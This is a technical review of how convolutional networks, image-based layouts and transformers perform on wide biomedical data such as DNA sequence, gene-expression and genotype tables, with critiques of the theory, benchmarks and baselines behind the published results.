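*The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) compares convolutional and locally connected networks with identical windows, so they differ only in weight sharing. The input has P positions with D features each, where D is much larger than P. A fixed convolutional network, the *teacher*, produces the labels by applying one filter at every position and summing the results. The *student* networks learn to reproduce the labels from a stream of samples, using each once.

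If the positions are uncorrelated, the convolutional and locally connected students go through the same sequence of errors, but the locally connected one needs P times as many samples to reach each error, where P is the number of positions. With four positions, it needs 4,000 samples to reach the error that the convolutional network reaches after 1,000. This is because each sample corrects the shared filter once per position but corrects each separate filter only once. Simulations with 1,000 features per position matched the theory.

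This saving stays the same as more samples arrive. Locality can matter more. Mori and Weber cite a 2021 study by Favero and colleagues, which found that in a simpler class of models, locality rather than translation invariance determines how steeply the error falls as samples are added.

The number of samples needed also depends on filter width. A convolutional student whose filter is as wide as the teacher's learns from on the order of D samples, while one with a wider filter needs on the order of D log D. A wider filter can match the teacher's pattern at several offsets. Early in training it partly matches several at once, and the error stays on a plateau until small random differences in the starting weights grow large enough to favour one. The researchers found this by solving their equations numerically and have not proved it.

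Correlation between positions changes the comparison. A shared filter makes similar errors at correlated positions, and these add up, while the errors of separate filters partly cancel. Suppose that every pair of positions has a correlation of c, that the labels are noisy, and that both students train for a long time with the same small learning rate. If the teacher's weights have an average square of 1, the convolutional network's final error is larger than the locally connected one's by a factor of

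1 + (P − 1)c · √3 / √(4 − c²).

For six positions and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3.2. Without correlation, the factor is 1, so the two final errors are equal.

A fairer comparison gives each network its own best learning rate for the number of samples available. The locally connected network then has the lower error when samples are few, and the convolutional network does when there are more. The stronger the correlation, the more samples the convolutional network needs to overtake the locally connected one. This may not make the locally connected design better for small, highly correlated tables, because the theory assumes normally distributed inputs and a new sample at every training step, so it leaves out the overfitting that comes from training repeatedly on the same 100 patients.

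### What shuffling the columns does

Locality and translation invariance both depend on the order of the columns. Suppose someone shuffles the 200 columns in the task with 20 patches of ten numbers, using the same random order for every sample in a dataset and a new random order for each dataset. Each dataset still contains the same information. The fully connected network still needs about 4,000 samples, because the order of the columns does not affect how well it learns.

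The convolutional network loses its advantage. The signal's ten values are now scattered over 200 columns, in a different arrangement for each of the 20 original patches. A window of ten neighbouring columns contains, on average, only 0.5 of the ten values in any one arrangement. A single filter of ten weights would have to fit 20 unrelated arrangements, which in general it can't do well with any number of samples. The locally connected network's windows also contain too few of the signal's values. A filter trained on one dataset would also be useless on the next, where the columns are in a different order.

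In a second task from Li and colleagues, the input is a ring of p pixels, exactly two of which are on, and the label is whether those two are adjacent or have one pixel between them. A convolutional network has a 99% chance of learning this task perfectly from nine samples, however large p is. Any method that ignores the order of the pixels, including a fully connected network trained with Adam, needs at least p/10 samples to get its error down to 25%. With 20,000 pixels, that is at least 2,000 samples.

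If the columns are shuffled at random before training, a convolutional network also needs at least 2,000 samples, averaged over the possible orders. The same bound applies because shuffling and then training is a method that does not use the original column order.

In a *permutation control*, researchers shuffle the columns and train the network again. If it predicts as well as before, it was not using the column order. A gene-expression table that lists genes alphabetically is already close to shuffled, because alphabetical order has little to do with which genes act together.

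### When position carries the meaning

Weight sharing can also fail to help when the columns are in a sensible order. In the simplest case, the signal still lies within one patch, but the patch is the same in every sample. The locally connected network then has only one pattern to learn, and Lahoti and colleagues' lower bound on the samples it needs falls from kd to d, or from 200 to 10 in the example. The bound for the fully connected network falls from 4,000 to 200. The convolutional network still needs about 30 samples, because it adds up the patches and cannot benefit from the signal staying in one place. Weight sharing therefore has no proven advantage over locality alone in this case.

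The problem is worse if the same pattern means different things in different places. Suppose the signal can again appear in any of the 20 patches, but its meaning is reversed in the last ten, so the original pattern has the label − there. The convolutional network produces the same output whether the pattern is in patch 3 or patch 17, so it is right half the time. This is no better than guessing, and more samples do not help.

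The other two networks need exactly as many samples as they did for the original task. Reversing the meaning in ten patches is equivalent to flipping the signs of the inputs in those patches, and neither network's training depends on those signs. Genotype tables resemble the task with reversed patches, since a 2 in one column and a 2 in another count copies of different variants, which can have opposite effects on a trait.

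A convolutional network can keep track of position if it skips global pooling and gives each position its own output weights. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz analysed such a network on tasks where the label depends on a few consecutive yes-or-no features at one fixed place. Their proof starts from random filters. If the label depends on five features, about 2,100 filters are enough for a 99% chance that all 32 possible patterns have filters that respond to them. The output weights then only have to pick out the right place and filters. The argument works equally well when each position has its own filters, so weight sharing brings no benefit on these tasks.

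Locality does give convolutional networks an advantage. Suppose the label depends on whether an even or odd number of five neighbouring features are on. A fully connected network begins with no information about which five matter. There are about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ sets of five among 20,000 features, and the first gradient is so small that training hardly starts. Lahoti and colleagues point out that this is a limit on computation, and that the proof gives no lower bound on the number of samples the fully connected network needs. The guarantee for the convolutional network also helps little with wide data, because the number of samples it requires grows much faster than the number of features.

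Using separate output weights for each position also undoes much of the parameter reduction from weight sharing. With 32 filters of width 9 on 20,000 inputs, the filters have 320 parameters, but a single output with a separate weight for each filter at each position has about 640,000.

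## What happens when convolutional networks are applied to genomic data?

Convolutional networks predict many properties of DNA from its sequence, because short patterns recur throughout the genome with much the same function. They are much worse at predicting how people differ. On tables of gene values, where column order is arbitrary, their advantage over simpler models is small or hard to verify.

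### DNA sequence

Proteins called transcription factors help switch genes on and off by binding to short stretches of DNA. Each one binds best to a pattern of letters called its *motif*, often about ten letters long. A motif attracts the same protein wherever it lies, so a network can detect it everywhere with a single filter. A filter of width 15 has only 61 parameters, and every place in the genome where the protein binds helps train them.

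The number of training examples is also large, because each example is a stretch of the genome, not a person. Sequence models learn from the *reference genome*, a standard human sequence, and from experiments that measured protein binding and gene activity along its whole length. Basenji2, a convolutional model from 2020, takes 131,072 letters at a time and makes a prediction for every 128. The genome has about 3 billion letters, enough for more than 20,000 separate inputs of this length and over 20 million labelled positions. Neighbouring positions are not independent, but n is still far larger than in any patient dataset.

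*Personalized gene expression prediction in the era of deep learning* (Dubey and Shen, 2026) traces how these models developed. DeepSEA (2015) had three convolutional layers, took 1,000 letters of DNA as input, and achieved a median AUROC between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the kind of measurement. Basenji2's predictions of gene activity had a correlation of 0.81 with the measured values. Enformer (2021) added transformer layers, which combine information from distant parts of a 196,000-letter input, and reached a correlation of 0.85. Its motif filters are still convolutional, but the later layers have to learn how a motif's effect on a gene depends on the distance between them.

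AlphaGenome (2025) takes a million letters of DNA as input. In *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, it beat the best other model in 22 of 24 evaluations on stretches of the genome left out of its training.

However, the correlations for gene activity overstate how well the models predict it. Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction*, found that the correlations largely reflect whether a gene is on or off. The models are worse at predicting the smaller changes in active genes that matter in disease.

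### Differences between people

Two people's DNA differs at roughly one letter in a thousand. Predicting how these differences change a gene's expression is a separate task from predicting which genes are active. If a model predicted each gene's average expression across the population for every person, its predictions would correlate strongly with the measurements across one person's genes, but it could not tell which of two people expresses a given gene more.

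In a benchmark that Dubey and Shen describe, Enformer's predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with measured expression across genes but only 0.045 across people. Three purely convolutional models had correlations between 0.007 and 0.037 across people, while PrediXcan, which fits a separate elastic net to the variants near each gene, reached 0.25. On a second dataset, of brain tissue, PrediXcan averaged 0.26 and Enformer 0.02. Enformer often predicts the wrong direction for a variant's effect, so its predictions for some genes are negatively correlated with measured expression.

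These comparisons gave the linear model an advantage because it had learned from hundreds of people in the same dataset, while Enformer's training data contained no variation between people. Three studies published in 2026 let the networks learn from this variation too, by *fine-tuning* them on people's own genomes and gene expression. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained network on new data.

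Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data*, fine-tuned Enformer on data from 421 people. The input was the 49,000 DNA letters around the start of each of 400 genes. The network learned to predict the difference in expression between two people, which directs training towards the few letters that differ. On new people, the average correlation between predicted and measured expression rose from 0.06 to 0.28, compared with 0.23 when the network was trained on one person at a time. Linear models trained on the same people did as well as the fine-tuned network.

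In *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026) fine-tuned Enformer on blood samples from 670 people and found that it generally performed about as well as elastic nets. Borzoi, a larger sequence model, did no better after the same fine-tuning. In *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes*, Spiro, Tu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small convolutional network on the reference genome and then trained it on personal genomes. With 859 people in the dataset, it predicted new people's gene expression about as well as PrediXcan.

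Matching linear models may be close to the best possible result, because both kinds of model mostly use common variants near the gene, and linear models already capture most of the variation that these variants explain. For the genes that PrediXcan predicted best, Spiro and colleagues found that their network stopped improving at about 400 people in the training set. Predictions for less predictable genes kept improving slowly with more people, which suggests that larger datasets would help for those genes.

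All three studies also tested the fine-tuned networks on genes left out of training. Shared filters should help there, since a linear model has no weights for variants absent from its training data. But fine-tuning did not improve predictions for new genes in any of the studies, even when Drusinsky and colleagues trained on about 11,000 genes. The networks seem to have learned which variants matter for each training gene, much as the elastic nets do, rather than rules that apply across the genome. When Rastogi and colleagues froze the convolutional and transformer layers during fine-tuning, accuracy hardly fell, so most of the useful learning took place in the last two layers.

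Spiro and colleagues did find some transfer to new regions for DNA methylation, which depends on sequence in a simpler way than gene expression does. Their network, trained on 100,000 regions of the genome in 513 people, predicted differences between people in new regions better than a network trained only on the reference genome. Adding regions increased the variety of sequence in the training data without adding people.

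Pretraining has some value even when accuracy is tied. Rastogi and colleagues found that a network with the same design but random starting weights did much worse. Their fine-tuned model was also better than the linear models at distinguishing variants that probably cause expression differences from neighbours that merely accompany them. Drusinsky and colleagues found a similar but smaller advantage, with an average AUROC of 0.74 against 0.71 for ridge regression.

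The ranking could still change. *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* reports that AlphaGenome predicted personal gene expression significantly better than its predecessor on 300 genes, and *xDecoder unlocks the potential of genomic foundation models* describes a newer method for adapting sequence models with data from only a few people.

### Genotype tables

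A genotype table contains the same variants without the surrounding DNA sequence. Neighbouring columns are correlated because people inherit nearby variants together in blocks. If the genotyping chip missed the variant that affects a trait, a combination of its neighbours may serve as a proxy for it. It is therefore reasonable to process the table in short windows, but not to use the same weights in every window.

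Shared filters suit genotype data poorly partly because the coding is arbitrary. Each entry counts the copies of one of two variants, say A rather than G, and counting G instead turns 0, 1 and 2 into 2, 1 and 0. In a linear model, changing the sign of one weight and adjusting the constant corrects for this. The same correction doesn't work for a shared filter, because each weight also applies to thousands of other columns whose coding has not changed. Even if every column counted the rarer variant, that variant would raise the trait at some positions and lower it at others.

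Correlations between neighbouring variants also vary along the genome and between populations. For some genes, Rastogi and colleagues trained models only on people of European ancestry and tested them on Yoruba people from Nigeria. The average correlation was 0.17, compared with 0.28 for genes whose training and test sets came from the same mixture of populations. Variants absent from the training data explained only part of the drop. The main cause seems to be that the models relied on neighbours of the causal variants, which accompany those variants less reliably in the Yoruba. The linear models also lost accuracy.

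Separate output weights for each position would avoid these problems, but they add back many of the parameters that shared filters save. The Danish psychiatric study instead gave each local window its own weights, which suits genotypes better.

### Turning a table into an image

The columns of gene-expression tables often have no meaningful order. In *Transfer learning with convolutional neural networks for cancer survival prediction*, López-García, Jerez and colleagues (2020) point out that convolutional networks were among the worst methods on most datasets in the comparison by Yu and colleagues described earlier. Several groups have therefore tried to create a useful order. They give each gene a fixed place in an image and set the brightness there to the gene's expression in each patient, producing one image per patient.

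DeepInsight, the method that made this approach popular, comes from Sharma, Vans and colleagues (2019), in *DeepInsight*. It works in four steps:

1. Turn the training table on its side, so that each gene is a point described by its values in all the training patients.
2. Use a method such as t-SNE, which places similar points close together, to arrange the genes on a plane.
3. Find the smallest rectangle that contains all the genes, rotate it and divide it into pixels.
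4. For each patient, fill the pixels with that patient's expression values.

Genes that fall close together in the image have to share a pixel. The largest dataset had 60,483 genes, but its 200 × 200 image had only 40,000 pixels.

A method called IGTD also places similar features together, but gives each feature its own pixel. It ranks all pairs of features by how much they differ and all pairs of pixels by how far apart they are, then swaps features between pixels until the two rankings match as closely as possible.

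Other layouts use biological knowledge. The simplest places genes in their order along the chromosomes. López-García and colleagues used KEGG BRITE, a database of gene functions, to divide the image into four rectangles for broad categories, then into 45 smaller ones for specific functions, and finally into genes. Only 7,509 of their 20,000 genes were in the database, so they dropped the rest. A gene with several functions appears several times, so the 7,509 genes fill 17,723 places.

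*Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* (Mostafa, Massoud and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynomap, which learns during training where to place each gene in an image. Each gene has two trainable coordinates and appears as a blurred spot whose brightness depends on its expression. Because the spots are smooth, gradient descent can move a gene slightly if that reduces the prediction error. With 4,000 genes, this adds 8,000 parameters that the network has to learn from the same labels.

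### What happens when researchers shuffle the genes

López-García and colleagues ran a permutation control. Their task was to predict whether a lung cancer would progress within 230 days of diagnosis. There were 855 patients, and the cancer progressed in about 9% of them. The networks were not trained from scratch, since the researchers had first pretrained them on 7,707 samples of 31 other kinds of cancer. The average AUROCs were:

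- 0.733 for the convolutional network with the gene-function layout
- 0.700 for the same kind of network with genes in random order
- 0.700 with genes sorted by their average expression
- 0.709 for a fully connected network, also pretrained
- 0.704 for the best classical method, a support vector machine on selected genes

The layout therefore made a difference, and with a random layout the convolutional network did slightly worse than the fully connected one, as the theory predicts when neighbouring columns are unrelated. However, the differences are small. Each test part had only about 15 patients whose cancer progressed, and the AUROC with a random layout had a standard deviation of 0.05 across test parts.

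The paper's p < 0.001 for the gain over random order overstates the certainty, because the test treated 50 results as independent although they came from ten re-splits of the same 855 patients. The researchers also tuned every model on the same splits that produced the final scores, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high. The classical methods had the further disadvantage of learning only from the lung cancer patients, and they did not include an elastic net on all the genes.

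Sokač, Kjær and colleagues reported larger effects in *Spatial transformation of multi-omics data unlocks novel insights into cancer biology* (2023). Their network, GENIUS, combines five kinds of measurement, including expression, methylation and mutations, as layers of one image, like the colour channels of a photograph. They trained it from scratch on about 2,300 tumours of six types and compared four layouts. Two kept the genes in their order along the chromosomes, one folded into a square and the other with one row per chromosome. The other two put the genes in random order, one in a square and the other as a flat list.

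| Target | Measure | Square, chromosome order | One row per chromosome | Square, random order | Flat list, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metastatic disease | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Cancer type | F1 score | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Chromosomal instability | error | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Patient's age | error | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

The F1 score combines sensitivity and precision, and higher is better. The errors are root mean squared errors, so lower is better. The square in chromosome order was best on all four targets and at predicting whether the gene TP53 was mutated.

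Gene order does not easily explain the results for metastatic disease, though. The two layouts in chromosome order put mostly the same genes side by side, yet their AUROCs differ by 0.15. The AUROCs of the two random layouts, which contain no information about order, differ by 0.14. Something other than gene order, such as how well the network trained on images of each shape, must account for gaps of this size. Elsewhere, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.83 for its chosen layout on this target, below the flat list's 0.84.

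The paper's counts of metastatic tumours give another reason for doubt. The metastatic share ranged from 92% for ovarian tumours to 23% for uterine ones. On these counts, a model that ignored the genes and scored each tumour only by the metastatic share of its cancer type would have an AUROC of about 0.76. Two of the four layouts did worse, even though cancer type is fairly easy to predict from gene expression. Sokač and colleagues also tested on a single split of the data and did not compare their network with a linear model.

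### How strong were the baselines?

In its original test, DeepInsight classified ten types of tumour with 99% accuracy, against 96% for a random forest. The networks were trained from scratch on about 5,000 of the 6,216 tumours. The other two baselines were also built from decision trees. The paper compared DeepInsight with no linear model, although penalised linear models classify tumour types very well. The paper's closest dataset to wide data had 1,427 text documents and 4,322 features. On that dataset, DeepInsight had 92% accuracy and the random forest 90%, a difference of about three documents in a test set of 143.

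Mostafa and colleagues compared Dynomap, which they trained from scratch, with eleven methods, including logistic regression, gradient boosting and the pretrained transformer TabPFN. Dynomap's clearest gain was on RNA from blood plasma, where it identified the type of cancer from 4,000 genes with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 78.6% for TabM, a recent network for tabular data, and 73.5% for logistic regression. Other margins were much smaller. In distinguishing cancer patients from healthy people by their platelet RNA, Dynomap was 94.4% accurate and logistic regression 94.0%. In classifying 54,865 mouse cells into 55 types, TabM was slightly more accurate than Dynomap, at 97.8% against 97.6%.

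Dynomap also classified breast tumours into the five PAM50 subtypes with 91.9% accuracy, compared with 89.6% for TabM. Bontonou and colleagues' logistic regression with an L1 penalty had a balanced accuracy of 92.3% on the same subtypes. The two studies used different splits and measures, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but they are not evidence that an image is needed for this task.

Mostafa and colleagues compared the learned layout with shuffled ones and found that genes important for the same class lay closer together than expected by chance. This shows that training organised the image, but not how much the layout improves accuracy. Measuring that would require training the same network with the genes fixed in random positions.

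*A Novel Deep Learning Method to Predict Lung Cancer Long-Term Survival* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combined two pathway-based images with each patient's age and tumour stage. The model had an average AUROC of 0.71 for five-year survival among 471 patients. It beat networks without the clinical data, but tumour stage is a strong predictor of survival, so we can learn little about the images from this gain.

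### What a layout can add

Arranging genes into an image with a layout computed from the training table adds no information beyond what the elastic net and the fully connected network already receive, but it makes some functions easier to learn. If nine neighbouring pixels hold genes that follow the same process, each with independent noise, a filter that averages them cuts the noise variance to a ninth. Ridge regression and the elastic net already get much of this benefit because they also spread weight across correlated genes. The image could help more if the outcome depended on a non-linear combination of such groups, but that combination is hard to learn from few samples, with or without the image.

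A layout based on gene functions adds information from outside the table. This may be why it beat random order in the lung cancer study, where sorting genes by their average expression brought no gain. But researchers could give the same information to a linear model, for example by adding the average expression of each functional group as a new feature, so a fair test of the image would include that baseline.

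Convolutional filters are efficient on DNA because a pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears. Images made from gene data also lack this property. A bright patch among immune genes means something different from one among genes for cell division, but a filter responds to both in the same way.

### Filters trained on photographs

Once a table is converted to an image, researchers can process it with a network designed for photographs, and can even start from weights pretrained on millions of photographs. This is attractive when samples are few, because only the last layers need much training. The early filters of such networks detect edges and textures. An edge in a photograph usually marks the boundary of an object, but an edge in a gene image is a product of the layout method, so there is no strong reason to expect these filters to suit gene data better than random ones.

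The evidence is thin. *DeepFeature* (Sharma, Lysenko and colleagues, 2021) classified ten types of tumour with SqueezeNet, a compact network for photographs. Its accuracy was between 96.6% and 97.9%, depending on how the genes were laid out in the image and how many were used. A random forest on genes chosen by logistic regression reached 96.6%, so the layout mattered about as much as whether the data was an image or a table.

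The same paper describes a 2020 competition in which 4,373 teams predicted how drugs work from their effects on cells. The winning team used two large networks pretrained on photographs to process DeepInsight images, and combined them with five other models. This shows that such images can be useful in an ensemble, but not how much the pretraining contributed. Measuring that would require training the same network on the same images twice, starting once from the pretrained weights and once from random ones.

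## Does attention cope better with thousands of features?

A convolutional filter can only combine neighbouring inputs, so using one on gene data requires first arranging the genes in some layout. Attention can combine any two features, wherever they are in the table. In theory, the number of samples it needs to find a few relevant features can grow with the logarithm of the number of features. But transformers trained from scratch on wide tables have mostly scored far below the lasso, and sometimes below a model that always predicts the most common class.

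### How attention processes one sample

A transformer for tables first turns each feature of a sample into a *feature token*, a vector of, say, 64 numbers. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Tabular Representation Corrector*, describe how a widely used design, FT-Transformer, does this: it multiplies a numerical value by a vector and looks up a vector for each category. For a gene j with expression xⱼ, the token is typically

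tⱼ = xⱼaⱼ + bⱼ

where aⱼ and bⱼ are trained vectors that belong to gene j alone. The network adds one extra token, which belongs to no gene and collects information for the prediction. An attention layer then updates every token in four steps:

1. It multiplies each token by three trained matrices, which gives a *query*, a *key* and a *value*.
2. To update token i, it multiplies the query of i with the key of every token j and adds up the products. This gives a score sᵢⱼ for each j.
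3. The *softmax* function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight of token j is exp(sᵢⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(sᵢₗ) over all tokens l.
4. The new vector for token i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Most transformers run several sets of matrices in parallel, called *heads*. A small fully connected network then processes each token separately, and the next layer repeats both steps. The prediction comes from the extra token at the end.

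### What the features share

All genes share the three matrices, so with tokens of 64 numbers the matrices have 3 × 64 × 64 = 12,288 weights however many genes there are. But each gene also needs its own vectors, because without them the network could not tell genes apart. Two vectors of 64 numbers for each of 20,000 genes come to 2.56 million parameters, the same number as in the fully connected layer of 128 units described earlier.

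A weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so attention doesn't depend on the order of the columns unless the tokens encode it. Language models add a vector for each word's position. Models for gene expression often leave this vector out, as *Transformer-Based Representation Learning for Robust Gene Expression Modeling and Cancer Prognosis* (2025) does for a pretrained transformer. Attention therefore doesn't assume that nearby columns are related. It also avoids the problem that shared filters have with genotypes, since the vectors of two SNPs can give the same value opposite meanings. But the network has to learn from the data which features matter and which belong together.

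A transformer of this kind is not rotation-invariant, because it builds a separate token from each original column. Grinsztajn and colleagues found evidence consistent with this when a transformer lost accuracy after they randomly rotated the features. The proofs that rotation-invariant methods need on the order of p samples therefore do not apply to it, but it may still need that many.

### The cost of comparing every pair

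With 20,000 features, one head in one layer computes 20,000 × 20,000 = 400 million scores for a single patient. Storing them as four-byte numbers takes 1.6 gigabytes. Software can compute the scores in blocks without keeping them all, but computing time still grows with the square of the number of features.

Pretrained models for gene expression reduce the number of attention scores in several ways. Some train on a random subset of the genes at each step, and *Rethinking One Gene, One Token* (2026) lets several genes share a token. *In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms* (2026) routes information through 128 intermediate tokens. If these tokens first attend to all 20,000 genes and the genes then attend to them, the layer needs about 2 × 128 × 20,000 = 5 million scores instead of 400 million.

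Comparing all pairs also increases the risk of overfitting. A network that can use the product of any two genes has about 200 million possible products. With 100 patients, the strongest chance correlation between a product and the label is about 0.54, compared with 0.4 for single genes.

### How softmax dilutes a single gene

If all the scores are equal, each of 20,000 genes gets a weight of 0.005%. To get half of the total weight, one gene needs a score that exceeds the others by

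ln(19,999) ≈ 9.9

because the exponential of its score then equals the sum of all the others. The table shows the weight of one gene for different margins, if all the other genes have the same score.

| Margin over the other scores | Weight among 200 features | Weight among 20,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 5 | 43% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 94% | 13% |
| 9.9 | 99% | 50% |
| 12.1 | 99.9% | 90% |

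A gene can be useful with less than half the weight, because independent noise partly cancels in a weighted sum. Suppose the values are the standardised expression levels. If the other 19,999 genes are independent, the standard deviation of their average is about 1/141 that of a single gene. The relevant gene then contributes half the variance of the output with a weight of 0.7%, which takes a margin of about 5. If every pair of the other genes has a correlation of 0.1, the noise cancels much less, and the relevant gene needs a weight of 24% and a margin of about 8.8 to contribute half the variance.

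### What a hundred patients can teach an attention layer

A simple model shows how many samples it takes to create such a margin. Suppose training gives each gene a score of c × r, where r is the gene's correlation with the label in the training set and c grows during training. The first steps of gradient descent do roughly this if the weights start equal and training can adjust each gene's score separately.

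The chance correlations of the p irrelevant genes have a standard deviation of 1/√n, as before, so their exponentials add up to about p × exp(c²/2n). The relevant gene has half the weight if

c × r − c²/2n ≥ ln p

The left side is largest when c = rn, and its value there is r²n/2. So the gene can only reach half the weight if

n ≥ 2 ln p / r²

For 20,000 genes, this is 79 patients if the relevant gene has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, 220 if it has 0.3, and 1,980 if it has 0.1. With 100 patients, the layer can single out the relevant gene only in the first case. Training for longer doesn't help, because a larger c also raises the scores of the noise genes, and the strongest of these eventually get most of the weight.

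The requirement grows with the logarithm of p, as it does for the lasso. But it is also nearly the same as requiring the real correlation to exceed the strongest chance correlation, so ranking the genes by their correlation with the label would work about as well as attention.

A real transformer probably needs more samples than this. Its scores come from shared matrices and the genes' own vectors, so training cannot set each score freely. At the start of training, each gene has only 1/20,000 of the attention weight, so changing its score barely changes the output, and gradient descent adjusts it slowly. The millions of other parameters can fit 100 labels without concentrating the weight on any gene. Once the training error is zero, further training does little to raise the relevant gene's score.

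### A bound that grows with the logarithm

*Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound on how many different functions an attention network can compute, which limits how far its test error can exceed its training error. The bound on the logarithm of this number grows in proportion to log(mT), where m is the number of samples and T the number of tokens. If each feature is one token, going from 200 features to 20,000 with 100 samples raises log(mT) only from 9.9 to 14.5.

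The softmax weights always add up to 1, so when the scores change slightly, the change in the output depends on the largest change in any score. In an ordinary sum, the changes could add up over all the tokens. Edelman and colleagues showed that attention can pick out a few inputs and that a small fully connected network can then compute any function of them, though it may need about 2ˢ parameters for s yes-or-no inputs.

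Several conditions limit what this means for a gene table:

- The bound assumes that the weights stay below a fixed size, but ordinary training does not guarantee this. Overcoming the dilution also takes larger weights as T grows, which raises the bound further.
- The vectors that identify the inputs are fixed in the main result. If training can change them, the bound could grow in proportion to T. Designs such as FT-Transformer do train them.
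- The bound limits the gap between training and test error. It does not prove that gradient descent will find the relevant inputs.
- It contains the square of the token length. With tokens of 64 numbers, 100 samples and 20,000 features, 64² × log(mT) is about 59,000. Even if every other factor were 1, the bound would be of no practical use until the samples numbered in the tens of thousands.

An experiment in the same paper gives more direct evidence. Each sample was a row of random bits, labelled 1 if three particular bits were all on. Edelman and colleagues trained transformers with standard settings, and the number of samples the models needed grew more slowly than the number of bits. With 400 bits, a transformer overfitted 100 samples but learned the rule from 200. Each of the three bits has a correlation of 0.38 with the label, so the estimate above gives a minimum of about 84 samples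 for 400 bits and about 139 for 20,000. The bits were independent and the labels had no noise, which makes the task much easier than predicting a disease.

Transformers also learned a harder rule, where the label depends on whether an even or odd number of three hidden bits are on, so no single bit correlates with the label. But the inputs had only 10 to 20 bits, and training used new samples at every step. With T features, gradient descent on batches needs on the order of T³ steps to learn this rule, or about 8 trillion for 20,000 features.

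### A task that separates attention from fully connected networks

*Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which each sample contains T random tokens of d numbers each and a list of q positions. The correct output is the average of the tokens at those positions, which change from sample to sample.

They proved that gradient descent trains a one-layer transformer to solve this task with vectors of only about d + q log T numbers. A fully connected network needs at least Td units in its first layer, however deep it is. Any token may be on the list, so the first layer must pass on all Td input numbers, and with fewer units it loses some combination of them.

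The "cannot" in the title is weaker than it sounds. In the paper's simulations, with 200 tokens of five numbers each, the theorem implies that a network needs at least 1,000 units to avoid error. But for a network with 999 units, the proof guarantees only that the error is at least about 0.1% of the variance of the correct output.

The training result also assumes unlimited data. The simulations drew 256 new samples at every step, and the error on longer inputs took about 10,000 steps, or about 2.5 million samples, to settle. Wang and colleagues list a guarantee for a limited number of samples as an open question.

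The task also differs from finding disease genes because each sample indicates which tokens matter. In a typical diagnosis, the same unknown genes matter for every patient, and once training has found them, a single fully connected unit can average them. The theorem is closer to cases where one measurement determines which others are relevant, for example if a mutation controls which genes predict a patient's response to a drug. The network would still have to learn this connection from the labels.

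### Transformers trained from scratch on wide tables

The broadest recent comparison is in *DynaTab* (Bin Habib, Doretto and Adjeroh, 2026), which tests more than 40 models on eight wide datasets with 62 to 203 samples and 2,000 to 22,283 features each. Four of the models are transformers for tables. AutoInt and FT-Transformer use attention between features, and SAINT adds attention between samples. TabTransformer applies attention only to categorical features, so its attention layers have nothing to process in a table of continuous expression values.

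The table shows accuracy in per cent on three of the eight datasets: GLI_85; airway cells from 187 smokers with and without lung cancer; and 102 prostate samples. The last column is the average rank over all eight.

| Model | GLI_85 | Smokers | Prostate | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common class | 69.4 | 51.9 | 51.0 | – |
| TabTransformer | 47.8 | 50.3 | 51.0 | 38.8 |
| AutoInt | 48.4 | 49.7 | 83.5 | 27.8 |
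| FT-Transformer | 52.5 | 56.5 | 85.0 | 27.6 |
| SAINT | 78.6 | 50.3 | 62.0 | 27.5 |
| Fully connected network | 85.4 | 59.1 | 89.2 | 5.9 |
| Lasso | 85.9 | 61.2 | 91.2 | 5.1 |
| DynaTab | 86.0 | 61.3 | 90.9 | 2.6 |

Bin Habib and colleagues suggest that the transformers did badly because they have too many parameters and need large datasets. The estimates above support this, but some scores are so low that they probably reflect failed training as well. On GLI_85, FT-Transformer's accuracy is 17 points lower than it would be if the model called every tumour grade IV. Two other networks scored below 28% on the same dataset, which is worse than always choosing the rarer class.

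Memory may have been one obstacle. Storing all the attention scores of a single eight-head layer for one GLI_85 tumour takes about 16 gigabytes, the full memory of one of the graphics cards in the study. The researchers report that transformers ran out of memory and that they used several processors to reduce the problem.

The gap nearly disappeared with more samples. On a table of brain-wave recordings with 2,132 samples and 2,549 features, FT-Transformer reached 96.5% and SAINT 95.6%, compared with 97.3% for the lasso and 97.5% for the fully connected network.

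### DynaTab's learned feature order

DynaTab reintroduces the order that attention ignores. It divides the samples into groups and, for each group, builds a graph that links features by similarity. It then looks for an order that puts similar features close together, strengthens the links between the most central features and removes weak links. Finally, it merges the groups' orders into one. A sequence model reads the features in this order, with a trained vector for each position. If the sequence model uses attention, each feature can draw only on the features before it. The time needed to find the order grows with the square of the number of features.

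DynaTab had the best average rank on the eight wide datasets, but its lead in accuracy was small. Its published accuracies average 85.1%, compared with 84.6% for the fully connected network and 84.0% for the lasso. On GLI_85, DynaTab came first with 85.96%, but five other methods reached 85.88%, a gap of less than a tenth of one tumour. The fully connected network beat DynaTab on two datasets, by 5.8 and 3.7 percentage points. A statistical test on the six best models found no significant difference between them (p = 0.13).

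The baselines also varied in strength. Bin Habib and colleagues state that they tuned every model with 150 trials per dataset, but the settings they list for one wide dataset, Arcene, include a recurrent network with its default architecture and a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 100 units, the software's default size. They did not include an elastic net in the comparison. Some of the published numbers may be copying errors, since SAINT and an unrelated model have the same mean and standard deviation on the prostate data (61.99 ± 14.45).

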